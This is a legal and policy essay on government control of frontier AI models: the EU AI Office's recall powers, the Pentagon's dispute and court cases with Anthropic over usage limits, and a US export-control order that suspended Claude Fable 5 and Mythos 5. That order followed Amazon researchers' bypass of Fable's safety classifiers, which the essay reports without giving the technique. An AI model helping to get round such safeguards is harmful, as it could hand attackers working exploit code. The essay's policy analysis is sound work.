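The EU requires its data-protection regulators to be fully independent of governments. The AI Office lacks this independence because the Act makes it part of the Commission. National governments nominate the 27 commissioners, and the European Parliament approves them. The Commission also negotiates the EU's trade agreements, so a decision to recall an American model could become part of a trade dispute. In September 2025, President Trump threatened the EU with trade retaliation within hours of the Commission fining Google.

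Such pressure hasn't stopped the Commission from fining American companies. In July 2026, it fined Google €890 million under the EU's law on digital markets, according to etailment. Recalling a model would be harder because it would also hurt European businesses that had built products on it. The Commission may be more likely to hesitate too long than to shut down a model for political reasons.

Supporters of the Act can point out that the Commission has to follow published rules, give reasons and defend its decisions in court. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, welcomed the legal certainty of the draft procedures in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*. These requirements constrain the Commission when a provider opposes a recall, because it can't rely on a danger that it refuses to explain to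 the judges. Publishing the rules also makes it harder for a company to complain that it didn't know them.

They are much less useful if the provider gives in. When the AI Office finds a violation involving an AI system, or accepts a company's commitments about a system, it must publish its decision, but Articles 88 to 94 contain no such duty for models. If a provider restricts its model after a private dialogue with the Commission, there may be no decision to challenge, and the provider's customers may never learn that the Commission asked for the change.

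## The Pentagon's attempt to change the terms on which Claude could be used

In early 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to make Anthropic lift two limits on military use of Claude. Officials in most disputes over control of AI want a company to stop or restrict a system, but here they wanted it to be available for more uses. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to cut the company off from federal agencies and defence contractors. Two courts have since ruled on parts of that response, under different statutes, and reached opposite results.

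### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon later adopted Claude Gov, a version for national-security users, which it accesses through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for this work were looser than its usual ones. They allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

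Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law does not address. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

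In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

### From an ultimatum to a blacklisting

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and everyone affiliated with it. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. This account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, who attended the meeting, and the government did not dispute it in court.

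Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful in the meantime. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation on X and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

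Hegseth announced the designation in a post on 27 February and formally made it on 3 March, and Anthropic received the notice on 4 March, so some accounts date it to February and others to March. The formal designation was narrower than the post. It excluded Anthropic from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon, but did not bar contractors from dealing with the company in their other business. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

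Civilian agencies had already started to act on the president's order. The government's personnel office blocked access to Claude the same day, and the Treasury and the housing finance agency announced they were ending all use of it. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with the company. Anthropic estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they stood.

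### What contract law allowed each side

Anthropic had no general duty to sell to the military. The Pentagon had no duty to buy from Anthropic either, since the Supreme Court said in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940) that the government, like a private business, may decide whom it deals with and on what terms. The Pentagon could therefore have let its agreement with Anthropic end and bought from a competitor. Hegseth told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns.

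A public agency can drop a supplier because it dislikes the supplier's terms, but not simply because it dislikes what the supplier says in the press. The Supreme Court set this limit in 1996, in the case of a rubbish haulier who had criticised the board of a Kansas county. It ruled that the government may not end a contractor's work in retaliation for protected speech, although it has more latitude with its contractors than with the public.

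The Pentagon most wanted Claude without the two limits, but it could not get that through contract law. At the February meeting, Hegseth praised the model's "exquisite capabilities." To get it on his terms, he needed either the power to compel the company or a penalty severe enough to change its mind.

### Could the Defense Production Act compel a retraining?

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Title I lets the president require companies to fill national defence orders before others, and to accept such orders if he finds them capable of filling them. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Wilful disobedience is a crime. The Pentagon routinely uses the priority power, which usually means only that a supplier delivers to the military first.

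The government never carried out its threat against Anthropic, so no court has decided how far Title I reaches in such a case. The answer depends on exactly what the government orders.

An order to keep supplying Claude Gov as it stood would be the easiest to defend, because Anthropic already made and sold it. An order to supply the same model without the two prohibitions would be harder to defend. The Commerce Department's regulations under the Act let a company reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government could answer that the phrase covers matters such as price and credit, and that Congress can't have meant to let a steel mill decide which ships the navy builds with its steel.

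Dropping the prohibitions from the contract might not be enough, because Anthropic's training can also lead Claude to decline tasks that the contract allows. The government might then order Anthropic to train a different version. The same regulations allow a company to reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, and a Claude trained to monitor Americans or select human targets would arguably be such an item. But Claude Gov was a special version for the government, so officials could describe further training as an ordinary change to the specification. Under the statute, the test is whether the company is capable of doing the work, which Anthropic plainly is.

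The nearest precedent under the Act is from March 2020, when President Trump invoked Title I to require General Motors to accept federal contracts for ventilators. A carmaker doesn't normally supply ventilators, which suggests the power can extend to products new to the company. But General Motors was already preparing to make them with a specialist manufacturer and did not contest the order in court.

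Apple's 2016 dispute with the FBI is a closer comparison on the facts, though it involved a different law. That February, a federal magistrate in California ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI get past the passcode protection on a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple objected that the government was forcing it to create a product that didn't exist and that it considered dangerous. It also argued that code is speech, so the First Amendment protects a company from being made to write it. The FBI found another way into the phone and withdrew its request before a higher court could rule.

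Anthropic would probably make the same free-speech argument against an order to retrain a model. The argument is fairly strong if the order concerns what the model says about politics or ethics, and weaker if the order concerns whether software can steer a drone.

Title I therefore looks like a sound basis for demanding continued supply, a contestable one for removing contractual limits, and a weak one for compelling new training. Compelling training would also be harder in practice than requisitioning steel, which the government can inspect on delivery. The government would need Anthropic's researchers to work on something many of them oppose, and officials would then have to test whether the model did what they had asked and whether it had any unwanted behaviors.

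### What the supply-chain laws were written for

Hegseth used two statutes that let the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems. Congress wrote the older one, section 3252 of Title 10, in 2010. According to the Senate report on the bill, the globalisation of the computer industry had left military networks exposed to counterfeit parts and malicious code. In its 2012 instructions, the Pentagon described the danger as sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements".

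Under section 3252, the secretary must first consult procurement officials. He must then find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell the relevant committees of Congress which less intrusive measures he considered and why he rejected them. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

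The newer statute, section 4713 of Title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It requires similar findings that the action is necessary and that milder measures are not reasonably available, but it describes the danger more broadly. Because challenges under the two laws go to different courts, Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
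|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, "or otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: exclusion lawful |

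### Judge Lin's injunction

The San Francisco case went to Judge Rita Lin. Anthropic claimed that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against it for its speech, and the Fifth Amendment by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. It also claimed that the designation violated the Administrative Procedure Act because it exceeded the authority granted by section 3252 and lacked a reasoned basis.

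To prove retaliation, a claimant must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same without the speech.

On 26 March, Lin granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the court decides the case. She relied heavily on the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and the Pentagon's internal justification cited the company's "hostile manner through the press". Lin called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" (quoted in Chambers' *The Department's War with Anthropic*). She also found that Anthropic was likely to win on its due process and statutory claims.

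The injunction suspended the president's ban, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and the designation under section 3252. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and officials could still switch to other suppliers by lawful means. It did not affect the exclusion under section 4713. Lin delayed the order for seven days so the government could seek emergency relief, but the government filed only an ordinary appeal. Both sides later agreed to put that appeal on hold until the Washington court ruled.

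### Her final ruling in August

Lin's final judgment of 27 August examined the Pentagon's evidence more closely. Nearly all of it was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The regulations required an assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael was the official negotiating the contract. Neither his memorandum nor Hegseth's letters to Congress discussed any milder measure. On 4 March, after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "we are very close here".

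The main risk cited in the memorandum was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down Claude once it was running on Pentagon systems, though the worry would be reasonable for a model on the developer's own servers. To change the model, the company had to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before using it. The government then argued that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version. Lin answered that many software suppliers could do that, and that only Anthropic's questions and public criticism set it apart.

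The government also argued that it would have done the same over the contract dispute alone. Lin pointed out that Anthropic had kept the two prohibitions for two years, during which it received a top-secret clearance and consistent praise. Nobody had called it a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth to bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic.

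The judge rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional authority, and she repeated that the Pentagon could lawfully end its contracts. She ruled for the company on the other main claims and set aside the designation because its errors went beyond procedure.

### The opposite result in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was more cautious from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the exclusion under section 4713 while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during the war with Iran, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

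On 25 September, the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that training restrictions into Claude counts as "manipulating" the product even if Anthropic's motive is good, because the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, because that statute requires an adversary and hostile intent.

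The majority also accepted Hegseth's finding that no milder measure would be enough. It reasoned that he could break with Anthropic entirely without examining Claude's uses system by system. It also found that Anthropic's chance to object afterwards satisfied due process, given the need to act quickly. The judges found no retaliation because the Pentagon had tolerated years of Anthropic's advocacy and acted only when the company refused the contract term.

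Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, which describe sabotage and malice, so it should cover only subversive or deceptive acts. On the majority's reading, she warned, the government could designate any contractor that openly enforces a lawful restriction the government dislikes. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* adds the example of a company that can suspend an online service for non-payment, which could count as a risk because it can deny the government access.

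The two courts disagree about why the government acted, but they were also reviewing different measures. A contract dispute is a plausible reason for removing Claude from Pentagon systems, but it doesn't explain why the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude, or why a contractor should have to stop using Anthropic in its private business. The evidence of punishment is much stronger for those broader measures, which only Lin reviewed. Lin also seems right that the surrounding insults are hard to reconcile with a mere change of supplier.

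Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the petition on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court does not appear to have decided yet. For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it, but the September ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the federal government.

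### Who should limit what the military does with a model

The government's first argument is accountability. Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may lawfully do, and voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. If the few developers that can build the best models all adopted the same prohibitions, they would in effect be setting military policy that nobody voted for. Commanders also need to know that a tool will work when they rely on it. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would need to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If his account is accurate, having to make that call would be a serious weakness during a missile attack.

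Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a version of this argument for a think tank aligned with President Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses, because this leaves commanders unsure what they can do with the technology.

In Anthropic's favor, the Pentagon's promise to stay within the law offers limited protection when the law is out of date and the government interprets it, often in secret. Anthropic also knows better than the Pentagon where its model fails. A manufacturer can set an aircraft's maximum load without claiming command of the air force, and Amodei said his restrictions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions. The Pentagon could also have refused the terms and bought from another supplier, with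 Anthropic's help.

A government that can cripple a company over its contract terms also affects people who are not party to the contract. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 employees of AI companies wrote that the measures discouraged the people who understand the technology best from discussing its dangers openly. Trade associations for government contractors said their members feared similar treatment.

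Both sides can have most of what they claim as long as there are several good suppliers, because the government can buy from another company and Anthropic can keep its limits. The conflict becomes much harder to resolve if only one company has a model the country urgently needs. An elected government would then have a good argument for some power to compel supply. But it should ask Congress for that power rather than rely on a law about sabotage, and the new law should say what officials must prove and whether they may order new training.

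The D.C. Circuit's decision may still give officials a way to get a model retrained without such a law. Under the court's reading, restrictions that a developer has trained into a model can justify excluding the developer from Pentagon work. A company that depends on that work might remove the restrictions as soon as an official mentions exclusion, and a judge would then have no retraining order to review.

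## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, while the Pentagon dispute was still in court, the Commerce Department used a different body of law, export controls, to restrict Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It told the company to stop giving foreigners access to them unless it first got an export licence. Anthropic complied by taking both models offline for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a note to clients from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June after private negotiations, and no court ruled on whether it had the power to impose it.

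### The voluntary review and the launch

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order that seemed to promise a lighter approach. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, told the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It also gave several agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary review. Under it, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom officials would help choose.

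Section 3 of the order adds that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing of new AI models. But section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and the order gives companies no rights they can enforce in court. A developer could take section 3 as a sign of the administration's intentions but could not rely on it if an agency used another power.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

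Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release. Such an approval would have had no legal force, since the agencies hadn't yet designed the review.

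Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who already knew about Mythos because large banks planned to use it, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*.

### Eighteen days under export controls

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Axios reports that the company had ninety minutes to comply. The Commerce Department did not publish the letter, but reporters saw copies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before Anthropic exported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the passage quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened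 criminal and civil penalties and set no end date. The restriction applied equally to Canada and China, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in California.

The letter's terms let Americans keep using both models. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users that evening. Its older models stayed available. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on users' citizenship, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. If it collects that data, a future order against foreigners might not affect Americans. That would make such an order less disruptive and probably more tempting to issue.

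Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. Four days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions about his evidence and legal authority.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again to allow Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could use it, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed under the restriction. Mythos 5 came back first despite having fewer safeguards, probably because the government could approve its users one by one.

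On 30 June Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. According to Maldonado, roughly 100 approved US institutions have access to Mythos 5.

### How export law came to cover a chatbot

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, part of the Act, which allows interim controls on "emerging" or "foundational" technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power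 before.

The department applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. Under their deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. For example, if an Indian engineer on a work visa opens a controlled technical file at her desk in San Francisco, her employer has, in law, exported the file to India and may have needed a licence.

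The letter's other ground was section 744.22(b) of the regulations. It lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

The bureau can impose this requirement through an is-informed letter, which takes effect as soon as the company receives it, without public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before it published a broader rule. The letter to Anthropic, by contrast, covered every foreigner in the world.

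The order also needed very few people's agreement. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the letter did not go through an interagency review and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026). The departments of State, Defense and Energy review a company's application for a licence to let even one foreigner use a model, but they do not have to sign off on an is-informed letter that bars all foreigners from using it.

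Each of the two legal grounds has a weakness. The power over emerging technologies is broad enough for a worldwide restriction, but the House members pointed out that the Act sets out a process of interagency consultation and public notice for using it. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether the department had followed that process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it. The military-intelligence rule allows the bureau to act at once, but it concerns particular countries and uses, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for basing a worldwide requirement on it. The department seems to have combined the breadth of one power with the speed of the other, and a court might well have questioned whether it could.

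### Weights, outputs and remote use

Whether export law covers a model also depends on what counts as the export. It could be the weights, the model's answers, or use of the model over the internet.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers model weights the clearest fit for export controls. A foreign intelligence service with a copy of the weights could run the model without any of Anthropic's safeguards. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that expressly controlled the weights of the most advanced models, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

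Without that rule, the department has to treat a model as technology under the older definition, which is information "required" to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown notes that the letter doesn't identify the other item. The deemed-export rule also covers technology and source code but not compiled software, and weights don't clearly belong to any of the three. The regulations exempt most technology and software that has been published, so this kind of order would have had little force against an open-weight model.

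A control on weights would not have justified cutting off Fable's users, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, and the company might have needed some of them to repair the safeguards.

Some of the model's answers could be controlled technology. If a user abroad asks for working attack code and gets it, Anthropic has arguably sent that user information needed to use a cyber weapon. Rozenshtein thinks the definition of controlled technology may cover this. But a contract summary isn't an export of controlled technology, even if the same model wrote it. The government could justify banning all answers to foreigners only by showing that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably separate out the dangerous ones, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

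The department relied most on its weakest legal argument, that using a model over the internet counts as an export. It needed this argument to cut off every foreign user. But in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, its own export-control bureau had said that using software remotely is not an export, provided the customer doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. The opinions are still on the bureau's website, and cloud companies have relied on them for years.

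In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Its supporters mainly worried that Chinese companies barred from buying advanced American chips could rent them through cloud services. According to Rozenshtein, the House acted because export controls had not traditionally covered such access. The bill is therefore some evidence, though not proof, that the department lacks the power it used against Anthropic. Legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt about existing law, and courts are wary of inferring the meaning of a 2018 law from what one chamber did in 2026.

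The government might have had a better argument under another part of the regulations, which restricts the help Americans may give to certain foreign intelligence services, even if nothing is exported. Running a model for such a service could count as help. But this argument would support a ban on serving particular organisations, and Anthropic would again have needed to know who its users were.

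### What a court could have reviewed

A judge might have upheld the order even if its legal basis was doubtful. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, including the rules on judicial review. A company therefore can't ask a court to set aside an export order merely because it is arbitrary or poorly reasoned. Anthropic used arguments of this kind against the Pentagon in San Francisco, but could not have used them against this order.

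The company could still have argued that the order violated the Constitution, for example by punishing it for its speech. It could also have argued that the department had acted entirely outside its powers, but that is very hard to prove. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged its place on the department's export blacklist. The D.C. Circuit said that such a claim requires the violation of a specific, clear and mandatory statutory prohibition. Reasonable lawyers can disagree about whether remote use is an export, so the department's reading might have survived even if it was mistaken.

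Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion is an American legal-technology company with staff in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows. Legion dropped the case once its access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the judge never ruled on either argument.

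Anthropic didn't sue. It had recently filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, at a valuation above $900 billion, and could hardly leave its best models offline during a long lawsuit it might lose. HSF Kramer advises other companies in this position to consider negotiating first. That is probably good advice for each company, but if they all follow it, no court will ever rule on the limits of the department's power.

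### Two accounts of the bypass

The administration's account comes mostly from people speaking outside any formal process. Rozenshtein reports the fullest version, which came from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. Anthropic's account comes from its statements of 12 and 30 June.

| Disputed point | The administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the bypass? | Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" | It was narrow and led to minor findings, some of them already known |
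| Did it give attackers anything new? | Officials published no comparison with other models | Less capable models found the same flaws |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused | Officials gave it only verbal evidence of one possible bypass |
| What did the government's testers think? | Kessler said the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risk | Testers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, agreed that the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong |

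Anthropic has the more specific evidence on whether the bypass mattered. It repeated the work in Amazon's report with other models and says that three less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do this too, including its own small Haiku 4.5. If these results hold, taking Fable offline denied attackers very little. But Anthropic chose and ran the tests itself, and outsiders can't repeat them without Amazon's report. Its first statement was also a little too reassuring, because it mentioned the discovery of flaws but not the exploit code.

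Both accounts of the refusal may be true. Anthropic thought the finding trivial and would have seen no reason to withdraw its main product, while officials who thought it serious would have called keeping the product online a refusal. According to the Atlantic Council, a White House official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". But a matter of hours is little time to examine a technical report and repair a safeguard, and the person close to Anthropic said the administration first contacted the company that same Friday.

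The best case for the government is that an official might reasonably have worried about the next bypass, however serious this one was. Somebody had got past Fable's safeguards within days of its release, and the underlying model was unusually good at hacking. Anthropic had said that no developer can make a model fully resistant and that someone would probably find a much broader bypass eventually. But the same reasoning would apply to every company with a comparable model, and according to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict the others.

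This made people suspect that the order was a continuation of the Pentagon dispute, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged the suspicion by publicly celebrating the order. But the administration also got OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model in stages. On 26 June, OpenAI gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had requested this. Officials were evidently concerned about more than one company, although OpenAI received a request rather than an order.

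### What Anthropic agreed to

The letter of 30 June based the withdrawal of the controls on several commitments by Anthropic, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026). The company agreed to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. The department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change.

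Anthropic published its own, longer list the same day. The company will give officials earlier access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will also assign staff to work alongside the government's testers, promptly tell officials about significant bypasses of safeguards, and set aside computing power for government testing and research.

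Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but which also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Customers couldn't use Fable for the about two and a half weeks it took the company to develop the fix and settle with the government.

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of a bypass. A bypass would score higher if it lets an attacker do things that existing tools can't, works for many kinds of attack, takes little effort to turn into a real attack, and is easy to find out about. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the bypass Amazon reported would have scored very low on the first criterion. The scale could help officials decide when to act, but they may not want to adopt a scale written by the companies it would apply to.

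In practice, the settlement resembles a licence. The executive order made early access voluntary, but Anthropic accepted similar duties under the threat of losing its market again. The government also kept its influence over Mythos 5. From 30 June Anthropic needed no licence to supply the model to anyone, but it still coordinated with officials over which further partners should get it.

The government doesn't appear to have published the letters, the list of approved organisations, its own tests or Amazon's report. It also hasn't explained what would have counted as a sufficient fix. Six days after the order, Duncan (2026) noted in *The Washington Post* that the government had given no official explanation. Other developers that want to avoid such an order have to guess how from leaked excerpts and Anthropic's account.

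### The framework due on 1 August

Kessler told Congress that the order was a step toward objective, government-wide standards for reviewing the most capable models, according to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026). The obvious place for those standards was the voluntary framework that the June executive order required by 1 August.

The executive order left most details open. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order didn't define "covered frontier model" and that the review might miss important models if big developers declined to take part. HSF Kramer noted around the same time that the government had not released any procedures, standards or definitions.

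The executive order doesn't require the agencies to publish the framework, and the tests behind it are classified, so the agencies could have met the deadline without the public learning how the review works. Five senators were still asking about the standards in August, which suggests that the agencies had not yet publicly settled what makes a model too dangerous to offer.

The June order may have changed the framework more than anything the agencies wrote. When asked how the government would get the next developer to come forward, Kessler said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer that hears this will probably take part, even if the scheme is called voluntary. But Anthropic had let the government test Fable before release, and the order still shut it out of its own market three days after the launch. Unless the framework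 also sets out what companies get in return for cooperating, some may decide it's safer to show officials as little as possible.

### Proposals for a fairer procedure

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish criteria for restricting a model already in use, and Congress to put them into law. It says the criteria should specify which abilities trigger a review, how serious a flaw has to be, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. The Council also wants Congress to make CAISI the lead evaluator, but warns that the centre is underfunded and has no confirmed director.

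The Council proposes requiring the government, in an emergency, to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before it suspends public access to a model. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours. The suspension would expire after thirty days unless the government renewed it with new evidence.

The expiry date wouldn't have shortened the Fable order, which lasted eighteen days, but it would have weakened the government's position in the negotiations, because Anthropic could have waited for the order to expire. The written finding would have mattered more, because the company could have answered a specific claim. But the required standard looks too strict. If officials learn that a model can help shut down a power grid, they shouldn't have to wait until somebody is using it for that. A better test would be "serious and imminent" harm, backed by evidence that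 the model gives attackers something they don't already have.

Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, bases her proposal on how the software industry handles security flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the company privately and gives it a fixed period to repair it before anyone publishes the details. She wants the government to report a bypass the same way, in writing, and escalate only if the company fails to fix it. Even then, she thinks officials should first try narrower measures, such as blocking one kind of request or limiting the most capable models to approved users. She notes that the department ended up with a tiered arrangement of this kind for Mythos 5.

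Maldonado's proposal fits the Fable case well, at least on Anthropic's account. The company could have kept the model online, blocked more cybersecurity requests for two weeks and installed the new classifier when it was ready. The proposal fits less well if criminals already know about the bypass, because they can use it until the repair is finished. Maldonado allows for this by accepting an immediate shutdown where there is a credible risk of catastrophic harm, but somebody still has to judge within hours, on incomplete evidence, whether the risk is credible.

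She also wants Congress to write the June executive order into law, protect confidential reports of serious flaws, and set up a standard rating for bypasses, similar to the one the industry uses for software vulnerabilities. Researchers and small developers would get exemptions for legitimate security work.

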